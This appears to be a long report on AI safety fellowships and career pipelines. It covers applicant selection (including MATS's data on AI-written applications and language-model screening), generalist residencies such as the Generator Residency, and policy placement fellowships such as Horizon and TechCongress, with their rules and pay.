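Linnik and Ismaili's interviewees disagreed about what to look for in applicants. Some put mission alignment first and would accept a committed applicant who knew little about the field. They argued that a new colleague can learn about the field on the job, but an employer can do little about someone who doesn't care about the problem.

Others put professional skill first. They argue that anyone willing to accept the field's salaries and uncertain career prospects has already shown some commitment, so further screening for it mostly drives away capable people. This argument works better for jobs than for fellowships, because applying for a well-paid, respected fellowship isn't much of a sacrifice. IAPS pays its fellows at least $18,000 for three months, and thousands of people apply, many of whom presumably just want a good start in policy.

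Fellowships exist to provide context, which gives them a different reason to be relaxed about it. A programme can teach a good deal of context in three months, but it is much less likely to make someone careful or committed who wasn't before. So a training programme should usually give less weight to context than an employer does, and more to skill and alignment. In practice, programmes vary. Horizon, which prepares specialists for public service in the United States, says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge above formal credentials (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*). IAPS puts good judgement first but also treats fluency in its AI topics as a key part of selection (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*).

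Some of IAPS's 2025 fellows already had plenty of context, having been fellows at GovAI, Pivotal or MATS. Others came from outside the field, such as Andrea Fiegl, who had directed more than $250 million of US government investments at the development agency USAID. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a cohort ranging from a second-year undergraduate to a former senior official responsible for US Army personnel policy. These lists show that outsiders can get in, but not how their chances compare with insiders'.

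Selectors can also mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment to its goals. A civil servant may worry a great deal about AI and still describe the problem in words that nobody in the field uses, while someone who has read the field's blogs can sound committed without being so. Commitment has become harder to judge as AI safety has become more separate from effective altruism, because employers used to treat that movement's fellowships and vocabulary as signs of shared values, and nothing has clearly replaced them.

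A question that MATS used in 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the two. Applicants ranked several risks from AI, and MATS scored each applicant from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched its own. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth as candidates they might take, but only 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth. How many types of AI safety activity an applicant had taken part in made almost no difference.

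MATS treats the ranking question as an easy and effective way to measure alignment. It seems better than counting courses, but it measures how much applicants agree with MATS. A well-read applicant could guess the expected order without caring about it, and a committed newcomer could have sensible reasons to choose a different one. The analysis suggests replacing the count of activities with a question about what the applicant has built, published or contributed. Answers to that would be harder to fake, though the question would still favour people who have had a chance to contribute.

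### Applications that AI writes and reads

Chatbots have made both problems worse. A well-written form used to be good evidence that an applicant could think clearly and cared enough to spend an evening on it. Now anyone can produce one in minutes, so it is much weaker evidence of either, and people can apply to many more programmes. In the example of 500 applicants, another 500 unsuitable ones would raise the number who wrongly pass the first screen from about 25 to about 50, while the number of suitable people would stay at four.

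MATS's *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) reports what MATS found when it ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants it could check. It flagged 42% to 52% of answers to questions on policy and technical governance, and 33% to 38% of answers to questions on experimental research.

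Some of those people had probably written their own answers, because Pangram makes mistakes, especially with people who aren't native English speakers and use a chatbot to correct their writing. For one question that nearly everyone answered, mentors later ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose answers were flagged and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers had penalised the flagged answers or whether the answers were worse. It recommended telling applicants clearly what use of AI it allows, which seems fairer than penalising them for breaking an unstated rule.

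Programmes can respond by relying less on applicants' prose. GovAI's reasoning test and Talos's interviews come soon after the form. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a form that takes about two hours. ERA then interviews roughly the top 20% of applicants and later contacts the referees of its favourites. None of these methods is completely safe, since applicants can also use AI during an unsupervised test or a recorded interview. A live conversation is harder to fake but takes much more staff time.

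Using AI to read applications can save time, but Zurek had heard that fellowship staff in spring 2026 mostly trusted it only to reject obvious mismatches. Human reviewers at large programmes had so little time per application that their decisions were likely to suffer too.

MATS was less cautious, and used a language model to screen applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. The model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then scored the rest against written criteria. The top 600 or so went on to the mentors, who made the final choices. MATS measured how often a candidate whom a mentor later ranked had a higher score than one whom no mentor ranked. Across all applicants, this happened 82% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But applicants with low scores never reached the mentors, so the 82% partly reflects the screen's own decisions. Among those who did reach the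 mentors, the figure was 68%. That is useful for ruling people out but not nearly good enough for choosing whom to admit, which largely agrees with what Zurek had heard.

Later in 2026, Kairos automated much of its own screening. It gave the number of applications as the reason and didn't claim that AI had become a better judge. Spending ten minutes on each of the 6,000 applications in a single round of SPAR would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's working time, and Kairos had 12 employees then. It didn't explain which decisions it had automated or how often people check them, so it's hard to know whether the earlier doubts still apply, though the models have improved since spring.

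### Places that stay empty

Zurek found that many fellowships, including at least a few in policy and governance, accept fewer people than they have room for despite having so many applicants. IAPS plans to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, but the final number depends on the quality and mix of applicants.

Places may stay empty because selectors run out of suitable people, as in the example with five among 500. Matching can have the same result. At IAPS, mentors have the final say on whether to work with a fellow, so a good applicant may not get a place if no mentor shares their interests. Mentors' time is limited, and an unsuitable fellow can use up a lot of it.

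The evidence on testing supports filling more places. If scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, the first person below it is probably about as good as the last person above it. A programme that has already paid for its office, speakers and staff should have a strong reason to turn that person away.

Some programmes now do more for applicants who just miss out. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its letter, including one that puts near misses on a waiting list and one that invites overqualified applicants to apply as teachers. Horizon invites the strongest applicants it rejects from its career accelerator to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington. Many others send every rejected applicant the same letter, and almost all of them advise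 people to apply again, which is poor advice for someone who applied to the wrong kind of programme.

### Shared records of applicants

An applicant whom one programme narrowly rejects could be a good choice for another, but the second programme usually has to assess them from scratch. Zurek suggested letting such applicants skip the first round of selection at other programmes. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, in which organisations can record what they know about their participants and job applicants and search for people to hire or train. Several organisations in the United States are testing it, and Kairos hopes it will eventually support a single application for many research programmes.

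Kairos calls the database "consent-first". Candidates will be able to see everything in their profile, add to it, or leave the database at any time. Many application forms already have a box that applicants can tick to let the organisation share their details with other employers. One commenter on the rejection-letter article had ticked every such box and been invited to apply for jobs as a result.

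Applicants who agree to receive job invitations haven't necessarily agreed to let other programmes see their test scores or an interviewer's opinion of them. Similarly, Thomas-Walters argues that because programmes collected application scores to select applicants, they would need fresh consent or a documented assessment that their interest is legitimate before using the scores to study careers. The rejection-letter article, which was not written by a lawyer, also expresses uncertainty about whether a shared database would comply with data protection law.

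Sharing decisions about applicants carries a further risk, even if everyone consents. At present, someone wrongly rejected by one programme can apply to another, which will probably make different mistakes. If two programmes each independently reject 20% of suitable people, only 4% are rejected by both. If the second copies the first's decisions, that rises to 20%. Organisations could avoid most of this risk by sharing recommendations but not rejections, although employers might then have doubts about anyone without a recommendation.

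## Residencies and projects for operations and field-building staff

In programmes for future operations staff and field-builders, a junior person usually works on a real project for between a week and five months, with advice from an experienced person, and leaves with work to show employers. The project is in effect a long work test. A 90-minute task can show that an applicant writes clear emails, but it takes months to find out whether they keep answering them when they are busy, such as in the week of a conference.

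Research fellowships use the same method, but outsiders can judge a research paper fairly easily. A successful workshop is harder to judge because an employer can't see whether the fellow planned it carefully or somebody else fixed problems on the day, so the mentor's account matters a lot.

It also matters who chose the project. Someone who noticed that the field lacked something and then supplied it has shown judgement about what is worth doing, which probably matters more to a field-building employer. An employer looking for an operations assistant probably cares more about whether the person can be useful to a boss, and doing a job that an organisation assigned shows that.

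### The first Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation built the Generator Residency around projects that residents choose themselves. It ran at Constellation's Berkeley workspace from 15 June to 28 August 2026. The organisers announced it in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* with plans for 15 to 30 residents, and they took 27. According to a listing on the Effective Altruism website, residents got $6,000 a month plus housing and travel, and most people from outside the United States could get sponsorship for a J-1 exchange visa. Projects had their own budgets, which the organisers called generous without publishing an amount.

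Helena Tran, who ran the residency for Constellation, and Roman Ross, one of the residents, wrote *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* (2026) with a third author. To find projects before the residents arrived, the three interviewed dozens of people at organisations such as Coefficient Giving and the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of how AI might develop. Many of these people had noticed problems that they had no time to fix. The interviews produced more ideas than the 27 residents could take on, and the three put some promising projects on Mangrove, a new online platform where volunteers can pick them up.

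In the first few weeks, residents were to write project pitches and revise them as they got to know the people who work at Constellation. This would be difficult to do from home, because much of the knowledge about what the field lacks is shared in private conversations. The organisers suggested projects such as a conference on a neglected subject, a fund that pays for promising students to visit a hub, or hiring systems for two or three small organisations that had none.

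Residents then carried out their projects, alone or in small groups. Their mentors came from organisations including FAR.AI and two Berkeley nonprofits that study risks from AI models, Redwood Research and METR. Seminars and individual meetings continued throughout, so that someone running a workshop would also learn what the researchers nearby were doing and why.

In the last stage, the organisers helped residents look for jobs, turn their projects into new organisations, or hand them over to existing ones. They hoped most residents looking for a full-time job would have one within a year. Selected residents could continue for another three months, full-time in Berkeley or part-time from elsewhere, and keep their stipend, housing and desk.

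The announcement described projects of roughly three months, but the whole residency lasted eleven weeks, and pitching took up the first few. Two residents organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals, and scheduled it for 11 September, two weeks after the residency ended, so a project like theirs almost requires the extension.

### Three residents' projects

Matt Handzel spent the summer as chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who was starting a new organisation. Most of the work was recruiting. Handzel wrote job descriptions, set up the application system, and contacted potential candidates. Unlike a typical project, the role had no obvious end and someone else set the priorities. But it closely resembled a job Handzel might later apply for, and Handzel thought it was the best way to learn how to start and expand an organisation.

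Another resident, Eliana Du, did similar work for Nicole Ross, who leads the Constellation team that hosts events and visitors. Du handled emails, helped with the search for a chief executive and made a worksheet for people about to join AI companies. Handzel and Du won't have a finished product with their name on it, but each will have a boss who depended on them for a couple of months, which may be more persuasive.

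Joe Hajj worked on training for new managers. As organisations grow, researchers and other staff start managing people, usually without preparation. Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety about what they found hard, wrote a curriculum based on their answers, and by August was testing it in a series of workshops with an adviser, Max Dalton. An employer can read the curriculum and ask the participants what they thought of it, but finding out whether they became better managers would take much longer than a summer.

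Bryan Sukidi worked at Kairos on Talent Commons, the shared database of applicants and programme participants. Organisations had been exchanging this information through personal referrals and spreadsheets in a dozen formats. By late summer, Sukidi and Kairos had built the core of the database and were preparing an early trial with MATS and Constellation. The project has produced a working product that can be inspected, but its success depends largely on how many organisations agree to contribute data, which one resident can't control.

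Other residents did work that was useful because it was temporary. Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran helped the AI Futures Project launch *AI 2040: Plan A*. They proofread the text, looked for faults in the website, checked some of the modelling by hand and helped with the launch event. After the launch, the organisation's core team went back to writing, and the two residents moved on to separate projects.

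### Projects that partners or mentors supply

GovAI's Applied Track used to resemble Generator more than it does now. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* advertised projects that fellows would choose themselves. Each fellow would have a mentor and spend two weeks exploring what project would be most valuable, then the remaining ten carrying it out. Applicants had to explain how the project would prepare them for a career outside research.

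By the time that cohort arrived, partner organisations were supplying at least some of the projects, and GovAI now says that it or a partner has pitched every Applied Track project. The partners in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. GovAI has since added Coefficient Giving and the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy to its list of example partners.

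GovAI hasn't explained the change, but there are good reasons for it. Two weeks is a sixth of the fellowship, and a newcomer may well spend them finding out that someone else is already doing the project. A partner that pitches a project presumably wants the result. It can also observe a possible future employee for three months. The disadvantage is that the fellow gets less practice at deciding what needs doing, a skill GovAI looks for when it selects people.

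The projects are more like ordinary jobs than many of Generator's are. Past fellows have managed a policy organisation's meetings with officials, planned how an AI safety organisation should present itself to the public, designed training for policymakers, and automated parts of an organisation's internal work. Fellows also attend weekly seminars on AI governance and meet to comment on one another's unfinished work. GovAI's research managers coach them on their projects and careers.

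The next round runs in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027. Participants receive £12,000, travel support, a desk and weekday lunches. GovAI's researchers present research to policymakers themselves, so it directs people who want to do this to its Research Track. Applicants who think of policy engagement as the non-research side of a think tank may therefore be considering the wrong track.

In autumn 2026 MATS started its Founding and Field-Building track for people who want to start an organisation, run a large project or help an existing organisation grow. MATS reasons that the field now has more promising ideas, and more money, than people who can take charge of an idea and carry it out. The first round was scheduled for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and paid $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. From January 2027 the programme lasts 12 weeks and pays $6,400 a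 month. Fellows may be able to continue for another six to twelve months.

Applicants choose between streams, each run by one mentor or a small group, and the streams have little in common. In one, a mentor from BlueDot Impact and the fellow spend the first one or two weeks designing a project together. The mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week, and more if necessary. In another stream, Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit concerned with the possible interests of AI systems, wants fellows who can run events or support its operations. It agrees on a project with each fellow, but the project must fit Eleos's priorities. Fellows post a daily update, as Eleos's staff do.

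Halcyon, which invests in and funds safety projects, gives complete freedom to fellows who want to build a product or an organisation, and they only need rough ideas when they arrive. Its priority for generalists is a single project, in which they go through thousands of people in its contacts database and work out who would suit the organisations it supports. This is probably better preparation for a recruiting job than founding something would be.

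Halcyon's mentors schedule 45 minutes with each fellow every other week, which comes to less than four hours over ten weeks, though fellows can also send messages or ask for extra meetings. BlueDot's mentor would spend at least ten hours. An employer who asks for a reference should find out how much of the fellow's work the mentor saw.

MATS expects some of these fellows to be experienced already. For one stream, which covers headhunting, research prizes and operations for an alignment team, it asks for a strong record inside or outside the field. Examples include leading a research fellowship and spending five years at a top consultancy with faster than usual promotion.

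The Astra Fellowship, which Constellation also runs, has offered field-building places for longer, but only a few. A call for applicants republished by Opportunities for Youth (2025) listed two field-building mentors, Alex Fields and Lauren Mangla, both of Constellation. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, fellows spend five months in Berkeley, receive $8,400 a month, meet a mentor every week and can get help with hiring and fundraising if they start an organisation.

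Field-building has become less distinct within Astra. The fellowship now has one stream for experimental research and another for strategy and governance. Mangla, who has since moved to the AI Futures Project, mentors in the second, alongside more than a dozen people from Coefficient Giving. Constellation still lists field-building among the subjects Astra's advisers cover, and field-building experience counts in an application. A field-builder can therefore get in, but will spend five months mostly among researchers, which is a good way to acquire context but less obviously a good way to learn how to run a programme.

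### Cheaper first steps

All of these programmes require people to stop whatever else they are doing. Ross, Tran and their co-author think the field loses most potential generalists earlier, when people know a fair amount about AI safety but have nothing to show a fellowship. Several cheaper schemes are aimed at people at this stage.

SPAR added a category for generalist projects in 2026, with applications open until 18 August. It included more than a dozen projects, covering field-building, communications, research and the internal workings of organisations. By comparison, SPAR had offered over 130 projects of all kinds in the spring, according to *SPAR Spring 2026*. Strong applicants who didn't suit any of the generalist projects could apply to a general "Megastream" instead.

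The generalist category uses SPAR's existing format. Participants work part-time and remotely for three months, so they can keep a job or stay at university. Mentors choose to give between two and ten hours a week. The programme ends with a Demo Day, where participants present their work to AI safety organisations.

Suitable mentors are harder to find for this work than for research. SPAR usually wants research mentors with about as much experience as a late-stage PhD student, and operations has no obvious equivalent. Some of the generalist mentors come from Generator, which had only just finished its first summer. These mentors know the field's current gaps well but may never have held the jobs their mentees want. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support SPAR's less experienced mentors, which should help somewhat.

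Gen Stream is much shorter, a one-week residential programme in London for about 15 people. It was piloted in 2026 by early-career generalists who had trouble entering the field themselves. It is looking for student AI safety group organisers who lack professional experience, and for people from fields such as events, consulting or recruiting who lack context on AI safety. Participants don't need to be able to code, but they must be willing to do unglamorous work.

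The working part of the week lasts five days. On the first day, participants hear about real problems from AI safety organisations and roughly map their own skills. On the second, they each do an individual work trial using ordinary office tools, such as spreadsheets and a chatbot, and staff evaluate their work. On the third, they try several kinds of task and interview the people whose problems they might work on. On the fourth, they work in small teams to build something for one of these organisations, and on the fifth they present it and get feedback. They leave with a portfolio, a recommendation about which sort of job would suit them, and a plan for the next 30 days.

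One day is very little time to build anything an organisation will keep using, so the team project is weak evidence of what any participant can do. The individual work trial may be more informative, because the participant did it alone and somebody assessed it. The week is also a quick way for people to discover that they dislike this kind of work.

Gen Stream's organisers present it as a step towards Generator, which they describe as an annual American programme for people who already have experience. An advertisement for the panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, where Tran spoke, described Generator as a programme for early-career generalists. Both descriptions can be true if "experience" means experience of AI safety. Nguyen, for example, was co-president of Stanford's AI safety group while at Generator.

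Other organisations have tried small schemes. In May 2026, the London co-working space LISA started its *Saturday AI Safety Studio*, in which up to 15 people with three to eight years' work experience spend a few Saturdays on problems brought by AI safety organisations. They work in small groups with mentors and can keep their jobs. Oxford's AI safety group considered adding a generalist stream to its two-week research bootcamp that summer, but dropped the idea, at least for now, according to an update to *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026). Gen Stream also warns applicants that a cohort may not go ahead if too few suitable people apply.

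### The designs side by side

| Programme | Who chooses the project | Who supervises | Length | Pay | Cohort | What the fellow can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | The resident | Mentors from several organisations | 11 weeks, plus 3 months for some | $6,000 a month, housing, travel | 27 | A new project, or a reference from a boss |
| GovAI Applied Track | GovAI or a partner pitches it | GovAI's research managers coach fellows | 12 weeks | £12,000, help with travel | Not published | Work that an organisation asked for |
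| MATS Founding and Field-Building | Fellow, mentor or both, depending on the stream | The stream's mentors | 10 weeks at first, now 12; extension possible | $5,000 a month at first, now $6,400; housing, meals, travel | Not published | A new organisation or project |
| Astra field-building places | Not published | A mentor, weekly | 5 months | $8,400 a month | A few | A project and a mentor's reference |
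| SPAR generalist projects | Mentors propose, applicants choose | A mentor, 2 to 10 hours a week | 3 months, part-time | Not published | More than a dozen projects | A project presented at Demo Day |
| Gen Stream | Teams choose from partners' problems | Mentors and evaluators | 1 week | Not published | About 15 | An assessed work sample and a portfolio |

The stipends differ less than they appear to once housing is counted. Astra pays $2,400 a month more than Generator, but Constellation doesn't list housing among its benefits, and a room in Berkeley could easily use up much of the difference. GovAI's £12,000 also has to cover three months' rent in London.

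Generator and the freer MATS streams best suit someone who wants to found or lead a field-building project, because they test whether a person can find a gap worth filling. The Applied Track looks better for someone who wants an ordinary job in operations or communications. These judgements are based on what the programmes let participants practise. Nobody has compared how those participants later perform at work.

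### After the fellow leaves

The programme hopes its residents will get jobs, but a project that one person thought of and ran can easily collapse when that person is hired. Generator's organisers partly anticipated this by offering the extension and by helping residents found an organisation or find a new owner for the project.

At least two of the projects were still going in the autumn. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), a directory updated in November, lists the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. M3 had changed a good deal by August, when its founder, Fernando Smith, was building a platform to match people in AI security without using mentors. The directory covers only programmes that take applicants, so it can't show what became of the rest. It wouldn't list a chief of staff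 or a one-off event such as the weekend that another resident, Chanden Climaco, planned for 40 leading competitive debaters.

Kairos drew a somewhat different lesson from running Generator over the summer. It decided that concentrating on a few large, permanent programmes had been a mistake, because many short-lived opportunities were worth taking even when no organisation was responsible for them. It is now setting up a special projects team and an incubator, which will support non-technical projects from early 2027. Either could take over an abandoned project, though Kairos designed both mainly to start new ones.

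Partner-supplied projects avoid much of this trouble because the organisation that asked for the work is still there when the fellow leaves. But if a fellow automates a partner's internal processes in March and leaves in April, somebody else has to repair the automation when it fails.

### Jobs that aren't projects

Much of operations work is doing the same things reliably for years, such as balancing the accounts every month, and people don't put that kind of work in a portfolio. A resident who spends the summer launching a new programme learns a lot about launching but little about running a programme in its fourth year.

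Ross, Tran and their co-author accept part of this criticism. They write that much generalist work doesn't come as separate projects and depends on skills such as hiring, management and organisational strategy. But their examples are making media about AI risk, political organising and writing in public, which wouldn't teach administrative tasks such as processing expense claims.

They have a better suggestion for students, which is to help run a university AI safety group. An organiser might handle operations, events and recruiting in a single week and find out quickly when something has gone wrong. The work also gives them repeated practice, since the group needs a room and an audience every week of term. The chief-of-staff posts at Generator and Halcyon's database project also come close to ordinary jobs.

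Employers can also assess people without a programme, by watching them work. The commenter on the Generator announcement whose organisation recruited its best volunteers described how it does this systematically. It holds volunteer days for side projects, such as solstice celebrations, and sees who gets things done. Before running a course on testing AI models, it trained a group of facilitators and then built a team from them. This gives an employer better evidence than a portfolio would, but it only reaches people who live nearby and can afford to work unpaid.

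### One label for many trades

A programme for "generalists" has to serve a future finance manager, a future recruiter and a future founder at once. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* (Linnik and Ismaili, 2026), Uladzislau Linnik describes facing this problem as an applicant. Research fellows worked on specific projects linked to possible jobs, but generalist opportunities combined different kinds of work, so it was less clear which job they led to. His first idea was a set of narrower fellowships, for example in operations for AI governance organisations.

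One commenter on the article argued that calling every non-technical role "generalist" hides the fact that each is a specialisation and helps make the field unattractive to capable people. Linnik and Ismaili replied that they use the term as shorthand for a cluster of roles and don't mean that the roles lack specialised skills. They had already divided the cluster into separate groups in an appendix.

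That is a fair defence of the word, but it doesn't help somebody designing a curriculum. A seminar on how to run a hiring round is useful to nearly everyone at Generator, while one on employment law would bore most of them. Narrow fellowships would solve this, but there may not be 15 good applicants a year for operations in governance organisations, or 15 vacancies for them afterwards. Small organisations also want people who can do several of these jobs. A sensible compromise might be to keep the shared cohort and give each person a mentor from the trade they want to enter. MATS's streams come closest to this, although most are organised around a mentor's cause or business rather than a trade.

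### Who does the teaching

Generator's selectiveness annoyed some of the people it rejected. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026), by an organiser of the AI safety group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that several rejected applicants used the online chat during the panel discussion in May to ask how a field so short of people could turn so many away. The panellists advised them to produce work that others could easily assess and to show that they took the risks seriously. The organiser thought this advice would help them beat other applicants but did not answer their question.

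A commenter on the essay answered that money is available, but programmes need experienced people's time, and those closest to the most important work can't or won't spare it. People on the edge of the field therefore do the teaching. The commenter said this creates an "air gap" between the programmes and the work they are supposed to prepare people for, and expected the gap to widen as the programmes grow. Others had compared the field to pyramid selling, in which the easiest way to get paid is to recruit the next person, but the commenter disliked the comparison because it implies bad intentions.

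Generator's first cohort gives this worry some support. At least 15 of the 27 residents spent the summer recruiting, training or matching people for AI safety, and some worked on other training programmes, including MATS's new track and Astra. If the shortage of generalists is as serious as Kairos and Constellation believe, this is a reasonable use of the residents' time, provided it eventually leads to more people doing work other than recruiting, training or matching.

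The gap was only partial, since residents worked in the same building as researchers and some worked for them directly. Andrew Wei recruited for METR, and Matthew Kenney built tools for researchers who study whether AI models have welfare. Placements like these also let an organisation correct a newcomer's idea of what it needs.

### Missing written procedures

Even a well-trained operations manager can join an organisation that has nothing written down. One person whom Linnik and Ismaili interviewed had joined a six-year-old organisation with no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down a series of former employees to find out why things were the way they were.

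The interviewee who raised the subject thought that AI safety might lack institutional infrastructure as much as it lacks people. That means documented processes, a routine for handing over work when someone leaves, and a way to measure whether an organisation is doing well. Another person was used to judging a business by its revenue, found no equivalent measures after moving into the field, and was having to help invent them.

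If this is common, training more people will achieve less than it should. A good operations manager at such an organisation builds up a system in their head, and their successor has to start over. Linnik and Ismaili suspect that the two problems make each other worse, because organisations without staff can't write procedures, and without procedures they struggle to attract and keep staff. They say the evidence is thin. Only one interviewee raised the issue directly, though several others described problems that fit it.

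Short projects could help here. In three months, a careful junior can write down how an organisation hires people, pays them and handles their departure, and the organisation keeps the document when the junior leaves. Gen Stream suggests building a small organisation's hiring pipeline or onboarding process, and GovAI's partners have had fellows work on internal systems. But fellows can only write down what somebody tells them, so the organisation's busiest people have to find time to explain how things work. Someone on the permanent staff then has to keep the document up to date, or within a year or two new staff will again have to ask former employees how things are done.

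## Fellowships that place people in policy jobs

Future policy staff can train in an ordinary job instead of on a project. Several nonprofits pay people to work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank for six months to two years. The host gets an extra staff member for free, and the fellow gets a reference from someone who supervised them daily.

Horizon, the largest of these programmes in AI policy, grew out of a hiring problem that its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had faced while recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.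 A fellowship moves most of that risk to the nonprofit that runs it. The host can try someone out for a year and let the placement end if it doesn't want to keep them.

The programmes follow similar steps. The nonprofit selects a cohort, teaches it how governments make policy, and introduces the fellows to possible hosts. Fellows and hosts interview each other. The nonprofit then pays the fellows during their placements and usually helps them look for a permanent job.

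### Who may pay someone to work in government

The US House of Representatives generally forbids private money for official work. The commission that proposed this rule in 1977 wanted a "wall" between official and private funds, according to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022). The House soon decided that free labour was a private contribution too, since lending an office a worker helps it as much as giving it money. But it made an exception for internships and fellowships that mainly educate the participant and don't give special interests an undue advantage.

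The exception requires that an organisation independent of the office run the programme and be willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members of the House may choose their fellows, but they may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices, or give a fellow duties that benefit the sponsor. In the House Ethics Committee's example, a pharmaceutical company may keep paying a scientist it employs while she spends a year with the Science Committee, as long as she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Fellows can't have House business cards, because these would suggest that the House employs them.

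The House defines a fellow as someone in mid-career whose usual employer still pays them, which doesn't describe an engineer who has resigned to join a fellowship. However, the exception also covers interns paid by an outside organisation, and another of the committee's examples approves a "visiting fellow" who lives on a programme's stipend.

According to a guide from the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021), the Senate leaves more to the individual senator, who decides whether a programme is mainly educational. The senator must also file a public form, the committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), stating who pays the fellow and how much. The senator files it shortly after the fellow's first four weeks, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves. Fellows with high salaries (the threshold was $132,552 in 2021) must also disclose their own finances.

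Federal agencies can borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and eligible nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy nonprofit, places many of its fellows under the act. FAS usually engages them as contractors without employer benefits and pays them an extra $2,000 a month for health and living costs. Think tanks are private organisations, so a nonprofit can pay for someone to work there without special permission.

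### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Washington. The institute reported in a job advertisement from early 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35, its largest cohort so far.

Horizon's newest round is for placements that start in 2027. Applications were due by 30 August 2026, according to Horizon's call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon planned to make most of its offers by the end of November, train the fellows from January to March, and match them with hosts in April and May. Most fellows will start work in the summer, nearly a year after they applied.

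The training lasts about ten weeks and is remote and part-time, so fellows can stay in their current jobs or at university. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. At the end they spend a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy. This helps them prepare for the next stage, when they decide which hosts to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. It says that most fellows get several offers and that nearly all find a host.

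Horizon has three levels:

- **Junior fellows** usually have less than three years of full-time experience and no PhD. Their placements last six months and are only at think tanks.
- **Fellows** usually have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. They can spend 12 months in Congress, an executive agency or a think tank.
- **Senior fellows**, a level that Horizon added for 2027, usually have at least 12 years of experience, including leadership. They also get 12 months, typically in posts where they lead a piece of work or advise senior officials.

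Some fellows get a second term, which can be in a different place. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that a fellow could spend a year at a think tank and then move to Congress, or the other way round. A year at a think tank gives a newcomer time to learn the subject and meet people who might later hire them in government.

In July 2026 Horizon was also recruiting for a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, described in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026). It sends people to executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Unlike the ordinary fellowship, which helps people change careers, it mainly helps the government fill an urgent gap. It is for people who already have relevant experience, including in government, and Horizon prefers candidates who hold or have held a security clearance.

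### TechCongress

TechCongress works only with Congress, and AI is one of many subjects its fellows cover. Its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 16th cohort, which started in 2026. Five work for senators and ten in the House. Eight are with Democrats, six are with Republicans, and one is helping the House Appropriations Committee modernise how it tracks its proceedings. Nine of the fellows' job descriptions mention AI. Jeremy Yu, for example, advises a Republican from North Dakota on AI and energy, including the infrastructure that data centres need. Others work on privacy, export controls or energy.

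The training is full-time and in person. TechCongress (2026) describes three weeks of orientation in January. In the first week, fellows learned how Congress and its committees work and mapped the groups that deal with them. In the second, they practised tasks such as writing memos and planning a hearing. Former fellows also took them through real efforts to pass laws on data privacy and algorithmic accountability. In the last few days, they learned how to research offices that might suit them. The orientation ended on 29 January with a reception on Capitol Hill, where they met staff from offices interested in a fellow.

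Interviews followed in February and March. TechCongress sends offices the names and biographies of the whole cohort, according to its guide *How to host a fellow*, and each office then uses its own hiring process. An office can host only one fellow at a time and may not add to the stipend. Once the placement begins, the supervisor doesn't have to report to TechCongress.

TechCongress fellows move to Washington before they have a host, which is riskier than Horizon's remote training. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* says that no fellow has failed to find a placement, but that page counts 95 fellows, and the total has since passed 130. In 2026, 16 fellows arrived for orientation but only 15 are on the list of placements, and TechCongress doesn't explain the difference. It had hoped to recruit 20, according to its announcement of the round. TechCongress (2025) gives 14 for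 the year before.

The next TechCongress cohort starts in January 2027. Early-career fellows, who have two to six years of experience, will serve until October, and senior fellows, who have at least eight, will serve until December. TechCongress hopes one or two fellows will specialise in climate and energy, government innovation, or the way the government funds and regulates science. People interested only in AI can still apply, but they should expect to spend part of the year on other subjects.

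### What the fellows earn

Pay at the two Washington programmes has diverged, as the annual rates in the table show. The 2026 rates come from notices by the Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress. TechCongress's 2027 rates come from a notice by America's Future (2026), a network for young professionals.

| Level | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | $75,000 | $78,000 |
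| Horizon, fellow | $113,000 | $130,000 |
| Horizon, senior fellow | did not exist | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress, early-career | $73,500 | $78,000 |
| TechCongress, senior | $96,750 | $100,600 |

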